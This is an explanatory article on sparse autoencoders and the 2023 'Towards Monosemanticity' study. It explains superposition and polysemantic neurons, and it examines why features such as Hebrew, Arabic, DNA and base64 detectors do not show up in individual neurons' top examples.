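# Language-model features that no single neuron reveals

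## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Interpretability researchers try to work out how it does this, and the obvious unit to start with is the single neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a limit of that approach in a very small model. The model had learned something about Hebrew, since a particular pattern across its neurons appeared on Hebrew text and made the model more likely to predict Hebrew characters next. The usual way to study a neuron is to look at the snippets of text on which it is most active. When the team searched these snippets for Hebrew letters, they found none for any of the 512 neurons in the layer, so studying the neurons one at a time in this way would have given no reason to suspect that the layer dealt with Hebrew.

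The team found the pattern with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple second network that looks for meaningful combinations of neurons.

### From tokens to top examples

Language models process text as tokens. A token can be a common word, part of a rarer word, or sometimes only part of a character, as often happens in scripts such as Hebrew. Almost all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their layout. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feedforward layer. Every layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's position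 to another's, while MLP layers work on each position separately.

The residual stream in the small 2023 model is 128 numbers wide. The MLP layer multiplies those numbers by a matrix to get 512 new ones. It then applies a nonlinearity, ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A second matrix turns the 512 numbers back into 128, which the layer adds to the stream. A neuron is one of the 512 positions in the middle, and its activation on a token is its value after the ReLU. The 512 activations together are the activation vector for that token.

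To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run the network over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation on every token, and read the snippets with the highest values, often the first twenty. If all twenty come from court judgments, they label the neuron "legal text". The method takes few resources and is easy to automate. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI had GPT-4 write such descriptions for neurons of the older GPT-2. But the method uses only a small part of the text. At twenty snippets each, 512 neurons yield about ten thousand snippets, drawn from a sample that may contain 100 million tokens.

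### Neurons that mix concepts

Often the twenty snippets have no common theme. One neuron in the small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Image models also have them. A well-known neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) thought polysemantic neurons were especially common in large language models, where neurons with one clear meaning seemed to be the exception. Such neurons are not necessarily a fault in training. The architecture fixes the neurons' axes, while training determines which directions carry meaning, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the two need not match.

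With 512 neurons, an activation vector is a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of neurons, with a positive, negative or zero weight on each. A single neuron is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero. Here, a feature is a direction that an SAE has learned, together with the rule for how strongly it is active on a given token.

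The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. There is room for the extra features because, although a 512-dimensional space has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Since these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like a faint activation of several others. This interference does little harm if features are rare, because two overlapping features are then seldom active on the same token.

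Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. This proves that superposition can happen, but the researchers thought it was very unclear how much of the result carries over to real language models.

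Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron fired at a time, and the neurons still became polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common situations, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the network can predict that token with certainty but must split its probability among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. A polysemantic neuron alone is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

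### Why neurons are a natural place to look

Even if any direction can carry meaning, individual neurons are worth examining because the ReLU acts on each one separately. In a layer of two neurons, for example, the ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore changes what the layer computes, and the neurons' own axes are called a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

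Layers read from and write to the residual stream, by contrast, only through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the network's behaviour unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates should therefore have no special meaning, but this is only approximately true. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, which should not happen if all directions were alike. After ruling out rounding errors and the normalisation step, they tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A later post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, contrasts Adam with plain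 gradient descent. If one rotates a network's parameters, trains it and then undoes the rotation, gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, while Adam gives a different one.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the activations inside an MLP layer, which have a privileged basis, from the layer's output after the second matrix, which does not. The claim that no single neuron shows a concept is only interesting when it is about the activations inside the layer, since no one would expect an arbitrary coordinate of the residual stream to represent a concept such as Hebrew.

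### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE receives an activation vector x, turns it into a longer list of feature activations f, and tries to rebuild x from that list. The first step, the encoder, is

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Here b_d is a learned offset, roughly the centre of the data, which the encoder subtracts first. The matrix W_e has one row per feature, and each row gives a score for how well the activation vector fits that feature. The second offset, b_e, raises or lowers the scores, so it can act as a threshold. The ReLU then sets every negative score to zero, and a feature with a score of zero is inactive on that token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this as the typical encoder. Some newer designs, such as TopK, change the last step. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest scores.

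The decoder then adds up the active features:

x ≈ b_d + Σ f_i d_i

Each d_i is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one with an entry for every neuron, and f_i says how much of it to add. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens, where x̂ stands for the rebuilt vector:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|

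The first term, the squared error of the reconstruction, keeps the features faithful to what the network computed. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total amount of activation and so pushes most features to zero on any one token. Without it, the SAE could reconstruct x accurately without disentangling anything. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too high, information is lost, and if it is too low, too many features are active at once for anyone to interpret. The penalty also lowers the values of features that should be strongly active, a side effect known as shrinkage. The directions must have a fixed length because otherwise, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in parallel work, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations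 smaller.

With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, an SAE has to infer 4,096 unknown feature strengths from 512 known activations, and many combinations of features can produce the same activations. Suppose there are only two neurons and three feature directions, with the first direction along neuron one, the second along neuron two, and the third halfway between. The activation vector (1, 1) could be the first two features together, each at strength 1, the third feature alone at strength 1.41, or any of countless blends of the two. If only one feature is ever active at a time, only the third feature alone fits. The L1 penalty also favors this answer, because its total strength of 1.41 is less than 1 + 1.

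An SAE can recover more directions than there are neurons only if few of them are active at once. If the first two features in the example really had been active together, the SAE would have given the wrong answer, and the loss would not have shown the error. In practice, the features found in 2023 were sparse, each typically active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, although the sparsity penalty had pushed them to be.

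Finding the best sparse representation of an activation exactly is computationally intractable in general, so an SAE approximates it in one quick pass. Bricken and colleagues considered this partly an advantage, because a stronger method might find features that the network itself could not use, since it has no such method.

The SAE receives only vectors, and nothing in the procedure specifies Hebrew or any other concept. People label a feature afterwards by looking at where it is active and what happens when they change it.

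### The experiment of 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons, which is about the simplest transformer that has an MLP layer. The training data was 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. They then trained a second transformer the same way, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights, and called the two networks A and B.

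The training data for the SAEs came from running the networks on 40 million passages and sampling activation vectors from 250 tokens in each. This gave 10 billion vectors, and each SAE was trained on about 8 billion of them, without repeats. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of the analysis concerns A/1, a dictionary of 4,096 features trained on network A. Its counterpart on network B, called B/1, was trained with the same settings but on activations from different tokens. In a label such as A/1/416, A is the network, 1 is the training run and 416 is the feature.

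Of the 4,096 features in A/1, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. "Towards Monosemanticity" excludes both groups, leaving 3,636 features. A/1's reconstructions are also imperfect. Using them in place of the MLP layer's real activations raises the network's loss by 21% of the amount that setting those activations to zero would.

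A one-layer model is easier to study because whatever the MLP layer adds goes almost straight to the output, so one can see fairly directly which tokens a feature makes more likely. The paper acknowledges that this simplicity also makes it less certain that the results carry over to models with many layers.

### Two senses of "invisible"

These features have been called "invisible" in two senses. The Hebrew feature is invisible in the strict sense that no neuron in the layer has Hebrew letters among its top examples. A search of each neuron's top twenty examples for Arabic script found one neuron, with a single Arabic snippet. *Towards Monosemanticity* still calls the Arabic feature "effectively invisible" at the level of neurons, in the looser sense that no neuron closely matches it.

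*Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's short summary of the paper, uses the word more broadly still. It lists DNA sequences, legal language, HTTP requests, Hebrew text and nutrition statements, and says that most such properties are "invisible" in the activations of individual neurons. But HTTP requests are one of the four things that activate the mixed neuron described above, so the word must have the looser sense for at least part of the list.

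The strict and loose claims require different evidence. Whether the strict claim holds depends on how many top examples are listed and what text was sampled, since a concept missing from the first twenty snippets might appear in the first two hundred. Testing it also requires a reliable way to recognise the concept. A program can easily find Hebrew because the script has its own block of character codes, but there is no such simple test for text about fantasy games, another concept in A/1. Testing the loose claim requires a measure of similarity between a feature and a neuron, usually the correlation of their activations over the same tokens, and a threshold for what counts as a match. This can be computed for every feature in a dictionary, so figures for whole dictionaries nearly always concern the loose claim.

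## Four features compared with the neurons of their layer

Bricken and colleagues compared four features of A/1 with individual neurons in detail. One is active on Arabic script, one on Hebrew, one on DNA sequences and one on base64, a way of writing binary data using letters, digits and two symbols. They chose these four because a simple program can recognise each kind of text from its characters alone. They say they "cherry-picked" the features to make the analysis easier. Where several features of A/1 respond to the same kind of text, they studied the most active one.

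For each feature, the team tested whether it is active only on the right kind of text, whether it is active on most of that text, and whether it changes the network's predictions accordingly. They also checked that the feature was not a copy of one neuron, and they looked for a counterpart in network B, which they found in all four cases. They describe the Arabic feature, A/1/3450, in the most detail.

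### Recognising text by rule

Checking whether a feature is active on Arabic text requires some other way of finding Arabic text. The team wrote a scoring rule for each of the four kinds of text and called it a proxy. For a string of characters s, the score is

score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

P(s) is the probability of the string in the training data as a whole, which the team estimated by multiplying the frequencies of the string's tokens. P(s | context) is its probability in the kind of text in question. The score is positive when the string is more likely in that kind of text than in the training data as a whole, and negative when it is less likely.

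For base64, the proxy treats all 64 permitted characters as equally likely, so a string of n permitted characters has probability (1/64)ⁿ. Any other character gets a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which effectively rules out a string containing it. Suppose "zF" makes up one in a million tokens of the training data and "the" makes up one in a hundred. In random base64, "zF" has a probability of (1/64)², or about 0.00024. This is about 240 times its frequency in the training data, so its score is about 5.5. The token "the" also contains only permitted characters, but its probability of (1/64)³ is about 2,600 times lower than its frequency in the training data, so its score is about −7.9.

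The DNA proxy works in the same way but uses only four characters, A, T, C and G, each with a probability of 1/4. With so few characters, short strings easily produce false positives. For example, the proxy gives "CAT" a probability of 1/64, far above the token's frequency in ordinary text, even though the token also occurs in text unrelated to genetics. The team therefore applied this proxy only to groups of at least two tokens.

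Arabic and Hebrew need a different rule, because their letters are not equally common. Here the proxy relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character and keeps most scripts in blocks of their own. By Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic) equals P(Arabic | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic). Putting this into the formula for the score makes P(s) cancel, which leaves

score(s) = log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )

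The proxy sets P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. Since Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6 and any other string about −16.4.

Tokens that contain only part of a character complicate this. Computers store an ordinary Arabic letter as two bytes, and the network's tokeniser often turns each byte into a separate token. The letter ث, for example, becomes one token for the byte D8 and another for AB. A lone byte belongs to no script, so the team sampled random occurrences of it and based its score on the fraction that came from Arabic text. A score of zero corresponds to a fraction of 0.13%, so even a byte that came from Arabic text only 1% of the time would have a positive score.

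A feature's activity on a token can also depend on the preceding text. For example, it might grow stronger towards the end of a long Arabic passage. The proxy therefore scores several strings of different lengths, all ending at that token, and keeps the highest score.

The script proxies also systematically and wrongly count spaces and punctuation as foreign to the script, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, because many languages share those characters. An Arabic feature that also activates on commas in Arabic sentences will therefore look less accurate than it is.

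### When the Arabic feature is active

A/1/3450 responds to Arabic script, whether the language is Arabic, Farsi or Urdu. Of the tokens on which it is active, 81% are in Arabic script, about 620 times the script's share of the training data. This share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

Bricken and colleagues put more weight on this test, which they call specificity, than on whether the feature catches every piece of Arabic text. A feature that is active only in one rare kind of text cannot be polysemantic in the usual way. The feature is very specific in the upper part of its activation range, but at the bottom three quarters of the tokens are not Arabic script, at least according to the proxy.

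The team cared less about the weak activations because these have little effect on the model's predictions. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. When they weighted each token by the feature's activation on it, most of the total came from Arabic text. But they suggested that a feature that is inconsistent at low activations may point slightly away from the direction that would best fit the concept, and they conceded that some polysemanticity may be hidden in the weak activations.

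A/1/3450 also misses some Arabic text. In a random sample of passages, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix ال ("al-"), the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature, A/1/3134, was active in exactly those five places. When a letter takes up two tokens, A/1/3450 is typically active only on the second, and A/1/3399 is active on the first. So A/1 represents Arabic script with a small group of features, of which A/1/3450 is the most active.

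To measure both kinds of error at once, the team computed the Pearson correlation between the feature's activation and the proxy, which they converted to a yes or no at a score of zero. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation was 0.74. For a rare kind of text and a detector that is simply on or off, the correlation is close to √(p · q), where p is the share of the detector's active tokens that belong to that kind of text and q is the share of that text's tokens on which the detector is active. A detector that was on for half the Arabic tokens and no others would therefore reach about 0.71. The real feature varies in strength, so its correlation also depends on whether it is strongest on Arabic tokens. Still, 0.74 is what one would expect of a feature that is seldom wrong when strongly active but misses part of the script, which neighbouring features cover.

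### What the Arabic feature does to the predictions

An SAE could find a pattern that is in the activations because it is in the text, but that the rest of the network never uses. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can silence or stimulate any neuron in an artificial network and watch how the network responds. They can do the same with a feature to find out whether the network uses it.

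Bricken and colleagues first estimated how much a feature, when active, raises or lowers the model's score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The model converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. In this one-layer model, only the MLP layer's second matrix, a normalisation step and a final matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits, lie between the neurons and the logits. The team multiplied the feature's direction by the two matrices, using a linear approximation for the normalisation step, to get one number for each token. These numbers are the feature's logit weights. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the weights matter, and the team shifted them to make the median zero.

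For the Arabic feature, most tokens have weights near zero. A separate, much smaller group has clearly positive weights and appears to consist of Arabic characters and tokens that help spell them. These include the bytes D8 and D9, one of which is often the first half of an Arabic letter. So the feature should make the network more likely to continue in Arabic script.

However, the calculation could be misleading if the weights were too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, if the feature were active only where other features had already made Arabic tokens extremely unlikely, or if the linear approximation were poor. The team therefore also removed the feature from the running network (ablation). They ran a passage through the network as far as the MLP layer and used the SAE to find the feature's activation f_i on each token. They then subtracted the feature's contribution,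 f_i d_i, from the activation vector and let the network finish its computation. They used the real activation vector rather than the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which left everything the SAE fails to capture in place, so any change in the predictions was due to the one feature.

In one short passage where the feature was active throughout, ablating the feature made the network worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting a full stop. The same pattern appeared in other passages, including some where the feature was about half as active, and the effects were larger where the feature was more active. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

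Bricken and colleagues also forced the feature to be active where it normally would not be. They gave the network the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, a prompt with an obvious continuation even for such a weak model. They then held A/1/3450 at its highest observed value, which they call pinning, and let the network generate text. They report that text generated with a pinned feature matches their interpretation of that feature, in this case Arabic script. They present pinning as a targeted way to steer a model.

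Pinning the Arabic feature at its maximum on a list of numbers creates a situation that would hardly ever arise naturally, so it shows what the feature can do rather than what it usually does. The ablations are better evidence of its usual effect because they use ordinary text and the feature's own activations. All three results are stronger evidence because the SAE's training didn't use the network's predictions, so nothing in it favoured a direction that is active on Arabic text and also makes Arabic text more likely.

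### The Arabic feature and its nearest neurons

A single neuron might still reveal the feature. Some networks have neurons with one fairly clear meaning, and an SAE could simply return one of those neurons as a feature, with a direction that lies along a single axis. Bricken and colleagues accepted that some features might be like this, but wanted to know that others were not.

They first searched every neuron's top 20 examples and found a single Arabic snippet. Of the other examples on that neuron's list, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic script, so a reader would take the Arabic snippet for a stray. The 512 lists contain 10,240 examples in total. Since 0.13% of tokens are Arabic, the same number of tokens picked at random would include about 13 Arabic ones. Arabic script is thus rarer among the neurons' top examples than in the text as a whole, and a researcher would have been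 more likely to find it by reading random passages.

Next they looked at the feature's direction, which has one coefficient for each of the layer's 512 neurons. The direction has length 1, so the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. If the feature were a copy of a neuron, one coefficient would be 1 and the rest would be 0. If it were spread evenly over the whole layer, each coefficient would have a magnitude of about 0.04. The Arabic feature lies between these extremes, with 27 coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude.

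The three coefficients largest in magnitude are all negative. A neuron's activation cannot fall below zero after the ReLU, so a negative coefficient can only offset activation that the SAE's other terms supply. Picking the neuron with the largest coefficient as the one that "stands for" Arabic would therefore select a neuron that the SAE turns down when it detects Arabic script.

A feature with many coefficients could still be a sharper version of a single neuron, with the other neurons only cancelling out that neuron's weaker and irrelevant responses. To check for this, the team looked for the neuron whose activation correlated most strongly with the feature's over about 40 million examples. They trusted this correlation more than the coefficients because, in earlier experiments, it had occasionally revealed a similar neuron that the coefficients had missed. They thought this might be because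 some neurons generally have larger activations than others, which affects the coefficients but not the correlation.

The neuron most correlated with the feature, number 489, responds to a mixture of languages other than English. Arabic script makes up only a small fraction of the text on which it is active. The tokens with its highest logit weights are also mixed, and include Russian and Korean tokens. Its weights for Arabic tokens are very slightly positive overall, though some are negative. The feature's logit weights, by contrast, cleanly separate Arabic tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. The team described the similarity between the feature and the neuron as real but minimal.

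Someone who looked only at neuron 489 might guess that the layer does something with foreign languages, but would have no reason to think the layer can distinguish Arabic from Korean.

### Hebrew

The Hebrew feature, A/1/416, is a less accurate detector than the Arabic one, with a correlation of 0.55 with its proxy compared with 0.74 for the Arabic feature. It is highly specific when strongly active, but it also responds weakly to other text, especially in languages with their own scripts. Some of its strong activations are on tokens that the proxy does not classify as Hebrew, but many of these appear to be the spaces and punctuation marks that every script proxy misclassifies.

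Part of the shortfall may again arise because a separate feature, A/1/1016, is active on the byte D7, which begins most Hebrew letters, and predicts the second half of the letter. The logit weights of A/1/416 fall into two groups, as those of the Arabic feature do. The smaller group is positive and contains the weights for Hebrew characters and fragments of characters, including D7.

The comparison with neurons is clearer for Hebrew than for Arabic, since the search of the neurons' top examples found no characters from the main Hebrew block of Unicode. Bricken and colleagues report that the neuron most correlated with the feature is again number 489, with a correlation of only 0.1, and that neither its activations nor its logit weights are specific to Hebrew.

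These two results support different conclusions. A correlation of 0.1 rules out a neuron that works as a Hebrew detector, but not one that responds to Hebrew. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and is on for one token in ten, including every Hebrew token. If Hebrew made up one token in a thousand, this neuron's correlation with a perfect Hebrew detector would be just under 0.1. Low correlation is expected whenever a neuron also responds to many other things. The empty search result shows that neuron 489 and the others do not reach their highest activations on Hebrew text, however they respond to it. This second result explains why someone who reads top examples would not see the feature.

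Hebrew is therefore the strongest example of a feature that no single neuron reveals, although the Hebrew feature matches its proxy less closely than the Arabic feature matches its own. This weakens the example only a little, because the feature's specificity at high activations and its logit weights both indicate that the layer treats Hebrew separately, and the search of the neurons does not depend on how well the feature performs.

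### DNA

The DNA feature, A/1/2937, is active on long strings of the capital letters A, T, C and G, which biologists use to write genetic sequences. No other feature in A/1 shares this role. A/1/2937 may stay inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active feature.

The DNA feature's correlation with the proxy is 0.8, and most of the disagreement comes from the proxy. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences. The feature and the proxy often differed at lower activations, so the team examined a random set of those cases. In all but two, the feature was active on a DNA sequence that the proxy had missed because it contained something other than the letters A, C, G and T. The proxy rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space. It also rejects the "5'-" at the start of "5'-TCT", which indicates which end of the strand comes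 first. This prefix is not itself a DNA sequence, but one should follow it, and turning the feature off made the network worse at predicting the next letters. The tokens with the highest logit weights are all combinations of the four letters, such as AGT and GCC.

Neuron 67 is the most correlated with this feature, but DNA makes up only a tiny fraction of the text that activates it. Neuron 227 has the highest coefficient in the feature's direction, but none of its top examples contain DNA sequences. Bricken and colleagues do not report searching the other neurons' top examples.

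The two neurons they describe are not enough to draw conclusions about the rest. Correlation is measured over all 40 million tokens, while a list of top examples covers only a neuron's highest activations. A neuron that is active on many kinds of text could have a low correlation with the DNA feature and still have a few DNA sequences in its top 20. The results so far show that no single neuron is a DNA detector, but not whether DNA appears on any neuron's list. This would be easy to check because the proxy already exists.

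### Base64

Base64 text looks like random characters, and programmers use it to put files into places that accept only text. The base64 feature, A/1/2357, has a correlation of 0.38 with its proxy. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the proxy, which accepts some text that isn't base64. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, pass as base64 because all their characters are permitted and they are unlike ordinary text. A/1 has a different feature for them, A/1/3817. A/1/2357 also misses some base64, since it is inactive on single digits inside base64 strings. One of two other base64 features covers those digits. In random examples from each level of activation strength, A/1/2357 still looks quite specific to base64.

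The base64 feature has positive logit weights for a group of base64 tokens, but this group is less clearly separated from the rest of the vocabulary than the Arabic group is. This is because a token either belongs to Arabic script or does not, whereas many base64 tokens also occur in ordinary text. For example, "fr" can occur in a base64 string but is also a common abbreviation for French, so strongly raising its probability is riskier than doing so for a token that rarely occurs outside base64.

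The neuron most correlated with the base64 feature is number 470, with a correlation of 0.18. Unlike the neurons closest to the other three features, it clearly responds to its feature's concept, but it also responds to code, HTML labels, parts of web addresses and much else. Its logit weights make base64 tokens somewhat more likely, but they increase the likelihood of other tokens more, such as the endings of filenames. The team concluded that the neuron helps to represent base64 but largely does other things.

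A researcher studying neuron 470 would therefore have some reason to suspect that the layer responds to base64, but not that it has features devoted to base64. Unlike the neuron, the feature shows that the layer separates base64 from the rest of this technical text.

### How the four cases compare

No neuron closely matches any of the four features, so all four are invisible in the loose sense. They differ in whether they are invisible in the strict sense, which depends on the neurons' top examples. For two of them, the published results do not include the search that would test this directly.

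| Feature | Correlation with proxy | Search of all neurons' top examples | Closest neurons described | Invisible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew, A/1/416 | 0.55 | No Hebrew found | 489: mixture of non-English languages, correlation 0.1 | Yes, in the strict sense |
| Arabic script, A/1/3450 | 0.74 | One Arabic example, on one neuron | 489: mixture of non-English languages, Arabic a thin sliver | In the loose sense; misses the strict one by one example |
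| DNA, A/1/2937 | 0.8 | Not reported | 67: DNA a tiny sliver; 227: no DNA in its top examples | In the loose sense; strict sense untested |
| Base64, A/1/2357 | 0.38 | Not reported | 470: responds to base64 among much else, correlation 0.18 | In the loose sense only |

The difference between Hebrew and Arabic is smaller than the last column suggests. It is due to one example out of 10,240, on a neuron whose other examples are almost all in English. A different sample of text might have left out that example or included a Hebrew one. Someone who labelled neurons from their top examples would have missed both scripts. The difference between these two and base64 is larger, because the neuron closest to base64 responds to it noticeably.

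The choice of features also limits how far the result extends. Bricken and colleagues needed concepts that a program could recognise, so they chose two scripts and two kinds of code-like string. All four are rare and look very different from ordinary English prose. Neurons might respond differently to legal language or text about fantasy games, which share most of their words with other writing. The team made this detailed comparison for four of the 3,636 features they kept in A/1, and they report searching every neuron's top examples for only two.

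## How a concept can be missing from every neuron's top examples

The Hebrew feature of A/1 is a clear signal in the layer, yet no neuron has Hebrew among its top twenty examples. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how both can be true. The calculation ignores the ReLU, so a neuron's value can fall below zero.

### Spreading a concept over many neurons

Suppose a feature for Hebrew is spread equally across 64 neurons. Its direction has length one, so each neuron's coefficient is 0.125 (64 × 0.125² = 1). On a Hebrew token the feature has an activation of 4, which raises each of the 64 neurons by 4 × 0.125 = 0.5. Suppose other activity in the layer also adds independent random noise to each neuron, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

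In any single neuron, Hebrew then raises the value by one standard deviation of the noise. That is too little to identify a Hebrew token, since noise alone raises about one token in six by that much. To read the feature, one multiplies each neuron's value by 0.125 and adds the 64 results. The Hebrew contributions add up to 64 × 0.125 × 0.5 = 4. The noise partly cancels out, and its standard deviation in the sum is √(64 × 0.125² × 0.5²) = 0.5. Along the feature's direction, Hebrew therefore raises the value by eight standard deviations, which noise alone almost never does.

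This explains why no single neuron is a good Hebrew detector, but not why Hebrew is missing from the lists of top examples. Those lists contain only extreme values, which even a small push makes much more likely. Suppose a sample has 10 million tokens, 0.1% of them (10,000) Hebrew, and Hebrew pushes the neuron up by one standard deviation. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and nothing else drives the neuron, the cutoff for its top twenty lies about 4.6 standard deviations above the average. The noise must reach that level for an ordinary token to make the list, but only 3.6 standard deviations for a Hebrew token, which is almost 80 times as likely. The list should then contain about 1.4 Hebrew tokens, compared with 0.02 in twenty tokens picked at random.

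All 64 lists together should contain about 90 Hebrew tokens, and the chance that they contain none is around 1 in 10⁴⁰. Spreading alone doesn't hide the concept, because someone reading the lists would keep seeing Hebrew.

### Stronger concepts that fill the list

Now suppose one of these neurons also responds to court judgments, which are as rare as Hebrew but raise its activation by five standard deviations. Court judgments then fill the top twenty, and the cutoff rises to about 7.9. A Hebrew token would need chance variation of 6.9 standard deviations to make the list, and the expected number of Hebrew tokens on it falls to about 3 in 100 million. The neuron responds to Hebrew as it did before, but a reader would label it "legal text" because every example supports that label.

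The competing concept has to be clearly stronger than Hebrew, as the figures below, from the same calculation, show. The last column assumes that each of the 64 neurons has such a competitor.

| Competitor raises the neuron by | Cutoff for the top 20 | Hebrew tokens expected in one list | In all 64 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competitor | 4.6 | 1.4 | 90 |
| 2 standard deviations | 5.0 | 0.4 | 25 |
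| 3 standard deviations | 5.9 | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| 5 standard deviations | 7.9 | 0.00000003 | 0.000002 |

If a single neuron had no competitor, its top examples would have a 76% chance of including at least one Hebrew token. The concept is invisible in the strict sense only if every neuron that the feature raises has a stronger competitor.

A layer with many features can easily have enough competing features. One that also has an activation of 4 needs a coefficient of 0.625 to raise a neuron by five standard deviations. The squares of its coefficients add up to one, so it can do this to at most two neurons, and covering all 64 would take at least 32 such features. A/1 has about seven features for every neuron in the layer. A smaller increase is enough if the competing concept is common. If it occurs in 10% of the text, raising the neuron by two standard deviations brings the expected number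 of Hebrew tokens down to about 0.002 per list.

How well real activations fit the bell curve is uncertain. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Meta's open model Llama-3.2-3B, using text that people had already labelled by topic or sentiment. A neuron's values for one label were close to normal. Depending on the dataset, between 91% and nearly all of the neurons passed a test that allowed a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the observed and normal cumulative distributions. But a neuron's top twenty tokens out of 10 million are the most extreme two in a million, and a test with that much tolerance can't detect departures from normal so far out. These "neurons" were also coordinates of the hidden state that passes between layers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to neurons after a ReLU.

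If extreme values are more common than the bell curve predicts, a push of one standard deviation gives Hebrew less of an advantage. With noise that falls off exponentially, for example, the expected number of Hebrew tokens per list drops from 1.4 to 0.08, even with no specific competitor for the top spots. The 64 lists together should still contain about five, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 200.

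### Neurons that a feature turns down

A negative coefficient hides a concept even without competition from other concepts. If the coefficient is −0.125, Hebrew lowers the neuron's activation by one standard deviation, and random variation must raise it by 5.6 standard deviations for a Hebrew token to reach the top twenty. The expected number of Hebrew tokens in the top twenty is about 0.0001, compared with 0.02 in a random list.

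A neuron that becomes less active on Hebrew text carries just as much information about Hebrew as one that becomes more active. In the weighted sum, a drop multiplied by a negative coefficient gives a positive number, so a feature with 32 positive and 32 negative coefficients is also eight standard deviations above the noise. But a list of a neuron's highest activations can't show what makes the neuron less active.

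Listing the lowest activations instead would not help much in a real ReLU layer, because a neuron outputs exactly zero on every token where it is off, so all those tokens tie for lowest. For the same reason, lowering a neuron's input carries information only where the neuron would otherwise be on.

### Concepts that never occur together

The calculation assumes that a network would put Hebrew and stronger concepts in the same neurons. It may do so because a neuron can represent several features without losing accuracy if they do not occur together, a proposed explanation that Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) report as background in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. Languages fit this well, since a passage in Hebrew is rarely also in Korean. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this is why neuron 489, which is most correlated with both the Arabic and the Hebrew feature, responds to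 a mixture of languages.

A strong competitor reliably hides a weaker concept only if the two almost never occur together. Suppose court judgments were as common in Hebrew as in other text. About ten of the 10,000 Hebrew tokens would come from court judgments and get both boosts, six standard deviations in total. Each would have a 3% chance of passing the cutoff of 7.9, so the expected number of Hebrew tokens on the list would be 0.3 instead of 0.00000003. Over 64 neurons with similar competitors, that would be about 19 Hebrew tokens.

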